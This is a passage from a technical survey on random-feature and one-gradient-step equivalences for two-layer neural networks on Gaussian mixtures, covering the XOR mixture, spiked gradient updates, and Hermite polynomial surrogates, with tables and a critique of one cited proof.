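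Refinetti and colleagues infer that the random parts of the updates average out from the agreement with simulations, but do not prove it. In *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022) prove a general theorem of this kind, which shows that a fixed set of summary numbers follows differential equations in the limit if their average changes depend only on those numbers and some regularity conditions hold. Their equations include a correction from gradient noise that disappears when the learning rate is much smaller than 1/d.

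For a two-layer network on the XOR mixture, the theorem uses 22 summary numbers. From random Gaussian weights, training first converges to a classifier with an error well above the optimum with probability 29/32. The remaining 3/32 can be interpreted as the probability that four neurons cover all four centres if each neuron is equally likely to move towards any centre, which is 4!/4⁴ = 3/32.

Extra neurons make it more likely that every centre attracts at least one. The same count gives a success probability of 62% for eight neurons and 78% for ten. These figures are rough because real neurons influence one another, but Ben Arous and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching an optimal classifier tends to 1 as the width grows.

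Refinetti and colleagues see the same effect in simulations with d = 800, τ² = 0.1 and 20 runs at each width. Wider networks reached the near-oracle solution more often, but the successful runs had about the same final error at every width. That error comes mostly from inputs that noise moves into a neighbouring cluster's region, where even the oracle misclassifies them.

### How many random features would be enough?

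Random features fail because the linear surrogate drops a small quadratic shift. The mean of feature i in cluster c also contains the term (h_2/(2τ²))·(f_i·μ_c)², which is the same for opposite corners. The average feature vectors of the two labels therefore differ, in coordinate i, by

(h_2/(2τ²))·[(f_i·u)² − (f_i·v)²].

For random f_i, the bracket has mean zero and typical size 2/d. Over p neurons, the distance between the two averages is h_2√p/(τ²d). The features vary around their cluster means by about h* in this direction, provided the fit suppresses the d directions that carry the linear signal. This costs little when p is much larger than d. With unlimited data and a width well between d and d², the error of least squares is then approximately

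Q( (h_2/(2h*))·√p/(τ²d) ).

For ReLU, h_2/(2h*) is 0.66 at every noise level, so the error depends on τ, d and p only through τ·d^(1/2)/p^(1/4), whose inverse square appears in the formula. Refinetti and colleagues found the same combination from their error formula. The curves for different noise levels, widths and dimensions coincide when plotted against it.

The table applies the approximation to ReLU features with τ² = 0.1, ten neurons per dimension and unlimited data.

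| Dimension d | Width p | Random-features error | Oracle error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | about 25% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | about 42% | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | about 47% | 2.5% |

At a fixed noise level, the error stays below chance as d grows only if p grows like d². When samples are scarcer than neurons, Refinetti and colleagues replace p with n, which gives the scaling variable

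τ·d^(1/2)/min(n, p)^(1/4).

This replacement comes from earlier results on random features and is not derived for the mixture. Its main consequence agrees with the earlier parameter count, which implies that learning a general quadratic target takes on the order of d² samples. The exact dependence on τ is less certain when the number of samples is the limiting factor.

The scaling variable also implies that when n and p are proportional to d, the noise τ must shrink like d^(−1/4). Equivalently, the distance between the centres, in units of the noise, must grow like d^(1/4).

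Cranston, Kemp and colleagues (2026) also analyze both scalings rigorously in *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data*. They study the n × n matrix of inner products between the samples' feature vectors. Each eigenvector of this matrix has one entry per sample. If an eigenvalue stands apart from the rest and its eigenvector correlates with the labels, a linear readout can use that eigenvector to classify the samples.

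When n and p grow in proportion to d and the noise level is fixed, the separated eigenvectors are provably asymptotically orthogonal to the labels. A simulation with ReLU, d = p = 15,000 and n = 5,000 shows this even when the centres are six noise standard deviations from the origin. Plotted along the top two eigenvectors, the samples form four distinct clouds that are still arranged in the XOR pattern.

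Cranston and colleagues add the quadratic shift to the linear surrogate. They find that a label-aligned eigenvector can appear once the separation grows like n^(1/4), or once n and p grow like d² at fixed separation. In both cases, the signal must also exceed a threshold.

The second Hermite coefficient must be non-zero in every case, so tanh features, which lack a quadratic term, cannot separate the labels this way even with d² samples. The theorems are about eigenvectors, not test errors, and they assume an activation with three bounded derivatives, which excludes ReLU.

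Changing the first layer can also avoid this failure. Cranston and colleagues add a rank-one term to the random weights, which raises each neuron's typical overlap with one centre direction from d^(−1/2) to about p^(−1/4). The squared overlaps then add up to an order-one shift across the p neurons, so an eigenvector aligned with the labels can appear at a fixed noise level when n is proportional to d.

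### When the clusters are further apart

Refinetti and colleagues simulate three separations between the mixture's centres with τ² = 0.05, using either ten trained neurons or 2d random features, where d is the input dimension. When the centres stay an order-one distance apart as d grows, the trained network's error doesn't depend on d, but the random features' error approaches chance.

If all distances grow like √d, the activation transforms the cluster means nonlinearly, so the XOR pattern becomes linearly separable in feature space. Random features and the trained network then both approach zero error as d grows.

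In the mixed case, the centres are order √d apart along one axis of the square (the large coordinate) and close together along the other (the small coordinate). The label is the product of the signs of the two coordinates. The large coordinate switches each ReLU neuron mostly on or mostly off, so one group of neurons responds to the small coordinate when the large one is positive, and another group responds when the large one is negative. A linear readout can give the two groups opposite weights to recover part of the product. Random features therefore do better than chance, and their error neither vanishes nor grows with d, but it remains higher than the trained network's.

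For a mixture with a cluster labelled +1 at the origin and a cluster labelled −1 on either side of it, random features also fall to chance accuracy when the centres are close, while a small trained network does not. Adding a bias to the models changes the learning curves only slightly.

### More samples make higher degrees learnable

The need for d² samples is part of a general pattern in which fitting a polynomial of higher degree requires a higher power of d. *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz, 2024) computes the test squared error of ridge regression on random features when the number of samples n and the number of features p grow like arbitrary powers of d. Between whole-number powers, the network fits the best polynomial approximation to the target, with the degree set by the smaller of n and p.

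| Smaller of n and p | What the network fits | Coefficients of the highest degree, d = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Between d and d² | Best linear function | 1,000 |
| Between d² and d³ | Best quadratic function | about 500,000 |
| Between d³ and d⁴ | Best cubic function | about 170 million |

The third column explains the steps. A polynomial has about d^ℓ/ℓ! coefficients of degree ℓ, and the network needs enough samples to determine them and enough neurons to represent them. According to Hu and colleagues, the error is roughly the larger of the error with unlimited neurons and the error with unlimited samples. When n and p are of the same order, the error can again peak at n = p. With many more neurons than samples, it can also peak near n = d^ℓ/ℓ!, where the network starts to learn the degree-ℓ terms.

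Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues had established the staircase for powers that are not whole numbers. Hu and colleagues completed it by adding the whole-number powers and the case where n and p grow at the same rate. Their theorem assumes inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere, a positive ridge penalty and targets with random high-degree coefficients, so it does not directly cover the XOR mixture.

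If the staircase carries over, XOR requires only the quadratic step. By symmetry, the best quadratic fit to the labels is a positive multiple of (u·x)² − (v·x)², and its sign is exactly the oracle's rule. Random features should then match the oracle when n and p are well above d². When d is large, the four-neuron network nearly matches it with far fewer samples. The error of random features is harder to predict when n and p are of order d², because the Gaussian surrogate can fail there for targets that depend on only a few directions.

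## How does one gradient step change the equivalent model?

The small networks that solve the XOR mixture update their first layer many thousands of times, and exact error formulas are hard to derive for a wide layer trained this way. A single gradient step is the simplest case in which the first layer depends on the data, and it still has an equivalent model. As described earlier, training takes one step on F with w fixed, then fits w by ridge regression on new samples. The width p is again proportional to d.

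### The gradient is a spike plus a bulk

The initial entries of w have variance 1/p, so w starts with length about 1. A gradient step on the squared error (halved) changes the weight vector of neuron i to

f_i + η·(w_i/(n√p))·Σ_j (y_j − s(x_j))·σ′(f_i·x_j)·x_j.

Suppose that the inputs come from a single isotropic Gaussian. The initial score s(x_j) is only of order 1/√p, so it is negligible next to the label. The slope σ′(f_i·x_j) fluctuates from sample to sample around an average of h_1. If we drop the score and replace the slope with its average, every neuron moves along the same vector,

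v = (1/(n√p))·Σ_j y_j x_j,

by an amount proportional to its own w_i. In matrix form, the step adds η(uvᵀ + Δ) to F, where u = h_1·w. The rank-one matrix uvᵀ is the spike. The bulk Δ contains everything that the two simplifications left out.

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, prove that the largest singular value of Δ is smaller than that of the whole gradient by a factor of about √n, up to logarithms. The squared entries of Δ still sum to the same order as those of the spike, but the slope fluctuations differ from neuron to neuron, so they spread this total over many directions instead of one.

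The vector √p·v is the average of y_j x_j, which is the weight vector of the averaging classifier. For two clusters at ±μ with labels ±1, it equals μ plus noise. For a label g(ξ·x) with a unit vector ξ, it equals c_1ξ plus noise, where c_1 is again the first Hermite coefficient of g. For the XOR mixture, the expected value of yx is zero, so v contains only noise.

The formula for v also shows why the second stage needs new samples. On an input x_i from the first batch, √p·v·x_i contains the term y_i‖x_i‖²/n, which is about y_i/δ. With one sample per dimension, the trained layer's input therefore includes each old sample's own label, while a new input has no such term. In simulations that reused the batch for small steps, Ba and colleagues found that the theory for fresh samples was accurate only above about two samples per dimension.

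### Small steps leave the surrogate linear

The effect of the step depends on how the learning rate η grows with the width p. Ba and colleagues multiply the gradient by √p, so the learning rates they call order 1 and order √p are of order √p and p in the notation used here.

When η is of order √p, the spike's singular value is comparable to the largest singular value of F. But each weight vector has length 1 and moves by only about 1/√p, so the neurons stay nearly orthogonal. For an odd, smooth activation, Ba and colleagues prove that ridge regression on the trained features has the same limiting test error as ridge regression on the linear surrogate h_1·F̂x + h*·z, where F̂ is the updated first layer.

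The step still lowers the error, because v correlates with the target and the spike amplifies, relative to the noise z, the part of each feature that depends on v·x. This reduction occurs at every fixed n/d and p/d if h_1 and the target's linear coefficient are both non-zero. It vanishes as p/d → ∞, because a very wide layer averages out the noise even without the step. The error can't fall below that of the best linear predictor, because the surrogate is linear in x.

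Many small steps eventually break this equivalence. In a simulation with ReLU, d = 512 and p = 2d, Ba and colleagues found that the surrogate began to overestimate the test error after roughly 30 steps. At about the same time, the network started to fit the nonlinear part of the target.

### Large steps give the neurons a shared input

With η = p, a single step is enough to break the equivalence. Write ω_i = √p·w_i, which is a standard Gaussian, and K = √p·v·x. Apart from the contribution of the bulk, the input to neuron i becomes

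f_i·x + h_1·ω_i·K.

Both terms are of order one. All neurons now respond to the same variable K, so their weight vectors overlap strongly.

For two clusters at ±μ, the large gradient step removes the extra error caused by the narrow random layer, even before the ridge regression. With a tanh layer and the second layer left at its initial value, the score is the average of ω_i·tanh(f_i·x + h_1ω_iK) over the neurons. For large p, this average approaches an increasing, odd function of K, which has the same sign as K, so the network makes the same predictions as the averaging classifier on the raw inputs. For ‖μ‖ = 1 and one sample per dimension, the error is 24%, compared with 31.3% for averaging on p = d random tanh features with the same number of samples.

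On the XOR mixture, K carries no information about the label when n is proportional to d, and one gradient step of this kind does not help.

For a single Gaussian with a nonlinear target, Ba and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error after a large step. Their clearest example uses the error function erf as both activation and target. Let t be the projection of x that determines the target, and suppose the spike points exactly along it. A neuron whose input is kt plus an independent standard Gaussian has an average output of erf(kt/√3), which equals the target erf(t) when k = √3. Because the ω_i vary, some neurons have k close to √3, and a second layer can give them most of the weight.

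The theorem then bounds the error by a constant times d/n once n/d is large enough, which no linear predictor can achieve. With tanh as both activation and target, the match is imperfect, but the error still falls below the best linear predictor's given enough samples per dimension. Ba and colleagues emphasise that the result depends on the pairing of activation and target, and that one step is probably too few in general.

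### Fixing the shared input restores the equivalence

An upper bound is weaker than an equivalent model, and the shared variable K prevents the usual argument from giving an equivalent model. If we fix K, neuron i applies the shifted function σ(a_i + ·), with a_i = h_1ω_iK, to the rest of the input. The weight vectors acting on that part are again nearly orthogonal. The shifts differ between neurons, but the central limit theorem for the score still applies, as it did when the cluster means shifted the neurons' inputs.

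For ReLU, the three numbers in the surrogate for one neuron now depend on the shift:

| Shift a_i | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the feature | 0.08 | 0.40 | 1.08 |
| Slope | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Noise | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Each column describes a linear function plus noise. The nonlinearity comes from how the entries change with K across the columns.

Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2024), in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, prove this conditional equivalence for isotropic Gaussian inputs and η of order p. Given K, their surrogate is Gaussian and matches the real features' mean, covariance, and covariance with the rest of the input. Its training and test errors have the same limits as the network's. The theorem assumes that the ridge solution, after rescaling by √p, has bounded length and no dominant entry. Training under an explicit constraint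 would guarantee this.

The surrogate implies that the network can learn only functions of the form g_0(K) + g_1(K)·x⊥, where x⊥ is the part of x orthogonal to v. For any fixed K, these functions are linear in x⊥, but the vector g_1 may change with K.

Dandi and colleagues illustrate this with the targets x_1 + x_1x_2 and x_1 + x_2x_3, where x_1, x_2 and x_3 are coordinates of the input. In both cases v aligns with the first coordinate, the only linear term. Random features can't reduce the squared error below 1 for either target, because the product has variance 1 and no linear component. After one step, x_1x_2 becomes learnable because it is linear in x_2 once x_1 is fixed, whereas x_2x_3 remains quadratic. In simulations with d = 256 and up to 16 samples per dimension, the step greatly reduced the error for x_1 + x_1x_2 but did not improve on random features for x_1 + x_2x_3.

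Width also affects what a network can learn in one step. A network with a bounded number of neurons needs a second step to learn x_1 + x_1x_2, because it can use x_2 only after some weight vectors have turned towards it. A layer with p proportional to d already has enough random weight vectors to represent linear functions of x_2.

If the target has no linear part, a batch of size proportional to d gives the spike no useful direction. Dandi and colleagues prove that one step needs about d^ℓ samples to find a useful direction, where ℓ is the lowest degree above zero with a non-zero coefficient in the target's Hermite expansion. If the number of samples is smaller than d^ℓ by any fixed power of d, only a vanishing fraction of each weight vector lies in the directions that determine the target. A purely quadratic target therefore needs about d² samples for one step, as many as random features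 need to fit it.

### An explicit surrogate and its error

Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Feature Learning in Two-layer Networks after One Gradient-step*, calculate the error after a large step. They take isotropic inputs, an odd activation, a label g(ξ·x) with ξ of length 1, and a uniform initial second layer, w_i = 1/√p. All neurons then receive the same shift. Three numbers describe the trained first layer:

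- the squared length of a weight vector without the spike, c = 1 + (η/p)²·Var(σ′(z))·⟨y²⟩/δ;
- the strength of the spike, r = (η/p)·h_1·√(c_1² + ⟨y²⟩/δ);
- the cosine of the angle between v and ξ, γ = c_1/√(c_1² + ⟨y²⟩/δ).

Here δ is the number of samples per dimension in the first batch and ⟨y²⟩ is the mean squared label. The table gives their values for η = p when both the activation and the target are tanh.

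| Samples per dimension δ | c | r | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0.37 | 1 |

A larger batch weakens the spike because it reduces the noise in v, which also makes v point more accurately at the target. The bulk Δ slightly lengthens each weight vector.

Let κ be the projection of x on the unit vector along v, and let F₀ be the first layer without its spike. The surrogate is

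h_0(κ)·1 + h_1(κ)·F₀x + h*(κ)·z.

For a standard Gaussian g, h_0(κ), h_1(κ) and h*(κ) are the mean, slope and residual of σ(rκ + √c·g). These three functions of κ replace the three constants of the random-features surrogate, and they reduce to those constants when r = 0 and c = 1.

Cui and colleagues adapt the theorem of Dandi and colleagues to obtain the conditional equivalence. They also replace the bulk with a random matrix whose rows are independent, which ignores any remaining structure in Δ. They then derive the test error from the surrogate using the replica method, which does not give a proof, though they suggest that Gordon's comparison inequality could supply one.

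The predictions still agree closely with simulations of networks trained with one gradient step at d = 2000 and d = 3000. For a sine target and tanh activation, the best linear predictor has a squared error of 0.064, and networks with a large enough first batch have a lower error.

The uniform second layer limits what the network can learn. Even when v points exactly along ξ, the squared error is at least the distance from g to the closest combination of two functions, h_0(κ) and κ·h_1(κ). Changing the learning rate changes these functions but doesn't add new ones. If the initial second-layer weights take k different values, each value produces its own pair, so there are generally 2k functions to combine. Random initial weights therefore help the network fit nonlinear targets.

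### Clusters add their own special directions

Demir and Doğan extend conditioning to Gaussian mixtures. Their clusters have mean zero and covariances

Σ_c = I + Σ_i θ_{c,i}·γ_{c,i}γ_{c,i}ᵀ,

with a fixed number of orthonormal directions γ_{c,i} in each cluster. The extra variances θ_{c,i} may grow with d, up to order d. The label can depend on one projection ξ·x, on the cluster, or on both. Allowing only one projection is natural here because one gradient step adds only one dominant direction to the weights.

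Large variances also change the gradient. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound on the length of v grows to √(‖Σ‖/p) and the bound on the largest singular value of Δ to ‖Σ‖/p, where ‖Σ‖ measures the spread of the data. The spike dominates as long as ‖Σ‖ is much smaller than d. When ‖Σ‖ is of order d, the two bounds are of the same order, so they no longer separate the spike from the bulk.

To find what has to be fixed, write an input from cluster c as x = Σ_c^(1/2)·z, with z a standard Gaussian vector. Split z into its projection on the space spanned by v and the γ_{c,i}, with coordinates κ_c, and the remainder z⊥. The covariance factor leaves z⊥ unchanged, and the gradient spike gives zero on it because it is orthogonal to v. The neurons' inputs are therefore

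F̂x = (F + ηΔ)z⊥ + F̂Σ_c^(1/2)Γ_cκ_c,

where the columns of Γ_c are v and the γ_{c,i}. Demir and Doğan call the first term the bulk and the second the structure. Once the cluster and κ_c are fixed, the structure is a constant shift for each neuron and the bulk behaves like the input to a random layer.

Even a random first layer has a shift of about √(θ/d) along a direction with extra variance θ. This shift reaches order one when θ is of order d, so a strongly stretched cluster can push neurons into the curved part of the activation without any feature learning. The gradient spike can add a shift of up to about η‖Σ‖/p, which is why the learning rate η and the data spread ‖Σ‖ enter as a product.

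The conditional feature map is

ν(c, κ_c) + Ψ(c, κ_c)·z⊥ + Φ(c, κ_c)^(1/2)·g.

The vector ν is the mean of the real features given c and κ_c. The matrix Ψ is their covariance with z⊥ and gives the linear part of the map. Φ is the feature covariance that the linear part does not explain, and g is independent Gaussian noise. Demir and Doğan prove that this map and the real features have the same limiting training error and, under an extra condition, the same test squared error. Their polynomial theorem allows a simpler model to replace the map for all but the largest step sizes.

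For labels that name the cluster, the error formula for Gaussian scores now needs an average over κ_c:

Σ_c ρ_c·E[ Q( y_c·m_c(κ_c)/√V_c(κ_c) ) ],

where m_c and V_c are the conditional mean and variance of the score. A cluster's scores need not be Gaussian overall, since they mix Gaussians with different means and variances.

### The assumptions on the clusters

Demir and Doğan require all the covariances to have the same trace. Otherwise, each cluster would have its own Hermite coefficients, as it does for random features.

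The zero means have a stronger effect on classification. If the label depends only on the cluster, the average of yx is zero, so v contains no average signal about the label. The noise in v is largest in the directions where the data vary most, which pulls v towards the γ directions when their variance is of order d. Because the cluster means are all zero, the network must tell the clusters apart by their shapes.

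A tanh network without biases can't separate zero-mean Gaussian clusters by the sign of its score. The score changes sign when x does, and each cluster is symmetric under that change, so half of every cluster falls on each side of zero. With labels ±1, the misclassification error is therefore 50% for any weights. This argument doesn't apply to ReLU, which is not an odd function.

In an appendix, Demir and Doğan relax the zero-mean assumption. A cluster mean acts much like another special direction, so they add F̂μ_c to the structure and require ‖μ_c‖² to be at most a constant times ‖Σ‖. They omit the additional bounds and support the extension with simulations, so the case of clusters at ±μ, where the spike carries the class signal, lacks a full proof.

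### What the proof borrows or assumes

The conditional central limit theorem comes from applying Hu and Lu's result to neurons with different shifted activations. Hu and Lu required an odd activation, but this is unnecessary here because the conditional map exactly matches the mean and covariance of the real features. The activation must still have bounded derivatives, so the theorem as stated again does not cover ReLU.

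The bound on Δ does not always guarantee that the bulk weight vectors are nearly orthogonal. It allows overlaps of up to about η‖Σ‖/p, which is larger than the required 1/√p when η‖Σ‖ is much larger than √d. Demir and Doğan note that the individual rows can be bounded more tightly, as in the isotropic analysis of Dandi and colleagues, but omit the derivation for mixtures.

Demir and Doğan's main addition deals with the conditional mean ν, which can have length of order √p, whereas the mixture equivalence theorem requires bounded means. They bound its effect on the scores instead of its length. Setting all second-layer weights to zero makes every score zero, so the training objective is half the mean squared label. The ridge solution's objective is no larger, so its mean squared training score is at most four times the mean squared label. This also bounds ν's contribution to the training scores,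 up to logarithmic factors.

The proof assumes that the learned second-layer weights are spread over many neurons. Demir and Doğan write that one can prove this with Hu and Lu's method or impose it as a constraint during training. Hu and Lu proved this only for an untrained Gaussian first layer, so extending their proof to F̂ takes substantial work.

Demir and Doğan state that the mixture theorem's condition on the loss holds unchanged, but that condition excludes squared loss. The bound on the training scores may be enough to fix this problem, but they do not give the argument.

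For the test error, Demir and Doğan also assume the mixture theorem's differentiability condition rather than deriving it from the properties of the data or the network. The theorem's other condition on the test error holds because ridge regression with λ > 0 has a single minimiser.

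## What polynomial degree is needed to match the trained network?

A learning rate of order √p leaves the surrogate linear. A learning rate of order p shifts every neuron's input by an amount of order one, and the surrogate depends nonlinearly on that shift. For learning rates between these two scales, the shift is small, so a few terms of a power series in the shift are enough. The number of terms needed depends on how quickly the shift shrinks as the network grows.

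### Larger steps add one power at a time

Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, analyse this intermediate range for a single isotropic Gaussian, with labels that depend on one projection of x. Let η ≍ d^β, where ≍ means "of the same order as". After the step, the input to neuron i is f_i·x + a_i. Up to the contribution of the bulk, the shift is

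a_i = (η/p)·h_1·ω_i·K,

where K = √p·v·x is the input shared by all neurons and ω_i = √p·w_i is the rescaled initial second-layer weight. The shift has size d^(−(1−β)).

Expanding the mean output of neuron i in powers of the shift gives terms (h_k/k!)·a_i^k. Each term is small, but across the p neurons the terms of degree k form a vector of length about √p·d^(−k(1−β)). The noise of the features in any one direction is of order one, so degree k matters only if this length doesn't vanish, which requires

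β ≥ 1 − 1/(2k).

The linear term therefore appears at β = 1/2, the quadratic term at 3/4, the cubic term at 5/6 and the quartic term at 7/8. (Moniri and colleagues multiply the gradient by √p, so their exponents are smaller by 1/2.)

Moniri and colleagues prove that, strictly between two thresholds, the limiting training and test errors stay the same if the trained features are replaced by the untrained features plus one rank-one matrix for each power that has appeared. Each entry of the degree-k matrix contains the k-th power of K for one sample times the k-th power of ω_i for one neuron.

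The reduction in test error depends on the target g and on γ, the cosine of the angle between v and the true direction. Let c_k be the coefficient of H_k in the target's expansion. For β between 1/2 and 3/4, the step lowers the test squared error by an amount proportional to c_1²γ². For β between 3/4 and 5/6, it also lowers the error by an amount proportional to c_2²γ⁴. The fourth power arises because H_2 of the learned projection has correlation γ² with H_2 of the true projection, so an inaccurate direction shrinks the quadratic reduction by a larger factor than the linear one.

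Within each range, the limiting error does not depend on the learning rate, so its plot against β is a staircase. A tanh network has no quadratic step because its h_2 is zero, and a ReLU network has no cubic step. If the target has no linear part, γ tends to zero and the gradient step doesn't change the limiting error.

In simulations with a shifted ReLU, d = 300, p = 500 and n = 1000, Moniri and colleagues compared two targets with the same linear part. One added Gaussian noise of variance 1 and the other added a quadratic term of the same variance, so both had the same γ. The two errors fell together up to about β = 3/4, then separated as the network began to learn the quadratic term. Moniri and colleagues warn that convergence to the limiting staircase can be slow.

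One gradient step gives only powers of a single direction, however large the learning rate. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) studies the first-layer weights after a second step. If the two learning rates are of order d^β₁ and d^β₂, with both exponents at least 1/2 and below 1, the number of learned directions is (β₂ − 1/2)/(1 − β₁), rounded down. For β₁ = β₂ = 0.9, this is four. If the second step uses new samples, the network can still learn only directions along which the target has a linear part. Reusing the first batch removes this restriction for suitable learning rates.

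### A Hermite model for Gaussian clusters

Demir and Doğan extend the polynomial description to their mixtures of zero-mean clusters, where each covariance is the identity plus extra variance in a few directions. The strength exponent β now combines the learning rate with the data spread:

η‖Σ‖ ≍ d^β.

Suppose that β lies strictly between (l−2)/(l−1) and (l−1)/l for some whole number l ≥ 2. The theorem replaces the activation by a polynomial of degree l − 1 plus noise,

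σ̂(x) = Σ_{j<l} (h_j/j!)·H_j(x/b) + h*·z,

with an independent standard Gaussian z for each neuron and each input. The scale b = √(d/tr Σ) is the typical length of an initial weight vector, and it tends to 1 unless the extra variance is of order d. After retraining the second layer, this Hermite model has the same limiting training error as the network. It also has the same test squared error, under the differentiability condition that the conditional theorem needed.

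| l | Range of β | Degree of the Hermite model | Noise h*, ReLU | Noise h*, tanh | Degree sufficient for isotropic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 1/2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 to 2/3 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 4 | 2/3 to 3/4 | 3 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 5 | 3/4 to 4/5 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 2 |

The last column follows from the thresholds of Moniri and colleagues. At β = 0.7, for example, Demir and Doğan's theorem uses a cubic polynomial, although a linear one is enough for isotropic data. The degree in their theorem is sufficient but not necessarily the smallest that works.

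The Hermite model keeps the first layer F̂ that the network learned with its original activation, so using the model requires first training that layer, or at least simulating its gradient step. The theorem reduces the activation to l + 1 numbers, the coefficients h_0 to h_{l−1} and the noise level h*, but it doesn't give a formula for computing the error from these numbers and F̂.

The theorem also concerns squared error, even when the labels identify clusters, and does not cover how often the network and the Hermite model assign the wrong label.

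### Where the ranges come from

Fix the cluster and the coordinates of the input along the special directions. The input to neuron i is then a constant shift a_i plus a Gaussian variable u_i. If the activation is smooth, its Taylor expansion is

σ(a_i + u_i) = Σ_{o<l} σ^(o)(u_i)·a_i^o/o! + remainder,

where σ^(o) is the o-th derivative and the remainder has size |a_i|^l. When u_i has variance 1, the average of σ^(o)(u_i) is h_o. The mean feature is therefore

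h_0 + h_1·a_i + h_2·a_i²/2 + …,

which for ReLU is 0.399 + 0.5a_i + 0.199a_i² − 0.017a_i⁴ + …. A polynomial activation with the same Hermite coefficients up to degree l − 1 reproduces every term of this series up to that degree.

The Hermite model must also match the covariances between neurons and between each neuron and the rest of the input. Both expand into sums of terms that multiply powers of the shifts by powers of the overlaps between weight vectors. Demir and Doğan move every term of total degree l or more into the remainder.

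They then bound the remainder entry by entry. A p × p matrix whose entries are all smaller than p^(−1−ε) in magnitude has a Frobenius norm below p^(−ε), so it can't affect the limiting error. By their Lemma 8, |a_i| is at most d^(−(1−β)), up to logarithms, so |a_i|^l is small enough if l(1−β) > 1, or equivalently β < (l−1)/l. The lower end of each range only ensures that l is the smallest number that works.

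Entry-by-entry bounds are stricter than necessary. In the covariance matrices, the shifts mostly rescale the rows and columns of matrices with bounded eigenvalues, so their effect vanishes whenever the shifts do. Only the mean needs higher powers, and because it is a vector with p entries, entries well below 1/√p are small enough. The condition then becomes l(1−β) > 1/2, which gives the thresholds of Moniri and colleagues for isotropic data.

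### Does the argument cover a large data spread?

Lemma 8 gives the same bound on the shift however β is divided between the learning rate and the data. Let α be the learning rate's share of β, so that η ≍ d^(αβ) and ‖Σ‖ ≍ d^((1−α)β). The shift has two main parts, which we can estimate separately.

The gradient spike contributes η·h_1·w_i·(v·x). The weight w_i has size 1/√p, and v has length at most about √(‖Σ‖/p). If v points in a direction of large variance, the input's coordinate along it has size √‖Σ‖. The product is η‖Σ‖/p, or d^(−(1−β)), which agrees with the lemma for every α.

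The other part of the shift comes from the initial weights and is about √((1+θ)/d) along a direction with extra variance θ. If β comes entirely from the learning rate, θ is bounded and this part is d^(−1/2), which is within the lemma's bound for β ≥ 1/2. If β comes entirely from the data spread, this part is d^(−(1−β)/2), which exceeds the lemma's bound for every β below 1.

In Appendix C, Demir and Doğan state that this part has size d^(−(1−β)), citing a concentration inequality for its square. The square does have that size when the data spread accounts for β, so a square root appears to be missing. More generally, the stated exponent holds only if β(1+α) ≥ 1, which for an equal split means β ≥ 2/3.

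| | Learning rate carries β | Data spread carries β |
|---|---|---|
| Shift from the gradient spike | d^(−(1−β)) | at most d^(−(1−β)) |
| Shift from the initial weights | d^(−1/2) | d^(−(1−β)/2) |
| Larger shift for d = 1000, β = 0.7 | about 0.13 | about 0.35 |
| Degree k matters from | β = 1 − 1/(2k) | β = 1 − 1/k |

The theorem may still be true when the data spread dominates. Repeating the entry-by-entry argument with the larger shift would require l(1−β) > 2, which roughly doubles the degree. At β = 0.7, the polynomial would need degree 6 instead of 3. But the length of the mean vector suggests a lower degree. The terms of degree k have total length √p·d^(−k(1−β)/2), which doesn't vanish when β ≥ 1 − 1/k. The quadratic term therefore appears at β = 1/2, the cubic at 2/3 and the quartic at 3/4, which are the boundaries in the theorem. The same estimate supports the theorem's degrees for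 intermediate values of α, but it only compares sizes and is not a proof.

A related theorem in *Signal-Plus-Noise Decomposition of Nonlinear Spiked Random Matrix Models* (Moniri and Hassani, 2024) supports this way of counting. It covers a symmetric noise matrix to which a rank-one signal is added before a nonlinear function is applied to every entry. The k-th power of the signal remains comparable to the noise if the signal's entries are at least of order d^(−1/(2k)) and the function's average k-th derivative is not zero. Substituting the table's two shift sizes into this condition gives the table's last row, although the theorem assumes a symmetric matrix and a feature matrix is not symmetric.

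Demir and Doğan (2024), in *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition*, study networks without feature learning. They fit only the second layer, on a single Gaussian with extra variance θ ≍ d^β in one direction. For odd activations and β < 1/2, they prove that a linear surrogate works if the target direction is unrelated to the stretched direction. If the two directions coincide, their bound guarantees that a cubic surrogate works. The entry-by-entry argument gives the same degree with the larger shift.

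Their simulations suggest that the cubic terms are unnecessary over most of this range. With d = 400 and the target along the stretched direction, they tuned a linear activation and a cubic activation to minimise the test error. The two had indistinguishable errors for β below about 0.4, and the cubic one was better above that. This value is reasonably close to the estimated threshold of 1/2, given the modest dimension.

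A power of the shift also has to help predict the label. In this random-features setting, the covariance between feature i and the label is a sum over degrees, and the degree-k term is proportional to the product of the k-th Hermite coefficients of the activation and the target. With θ = √d, a linear surrogate was enough for tanh features with a ReLU target and for ReLU features with a tanh target, because tanh has no quadratic term and ReLU has no cubic term. When the activation and target were both ReLU or both tanh, the linear surrogate failed and the polynomial one closely matched the simulated error. The tanh pair needed its cubic term even though β = 1/2 is below the estimated cubic threshold of 2/3, so the asymptotic thresholds are only approximate at d = 400.

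### Clusters with the same centre need even terms

Whether a Hermite model can classify depends on more than its degree. When the labels correspond to zero-mean clusters, a score that is an odd function of the input misclassifies half of each cluster. Tanh networks without an intercept and polynomials with only odd Hermite terms both produce such scores, so raising the polynomial's degree from 1 to 3 or 5 doesn't help.

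The constant term h_0 acts as an intercept, but it is not enough for a network trained with squared loss. If one cluster's scores vary more than the other's, a linear score with a suitable threshold can do better than chance, since most scores far from zero come from the more variable cluster. But squared loss does not favor the weights for such a score, because the average of y·x is zero and the label therefore has no linear relation to the input.

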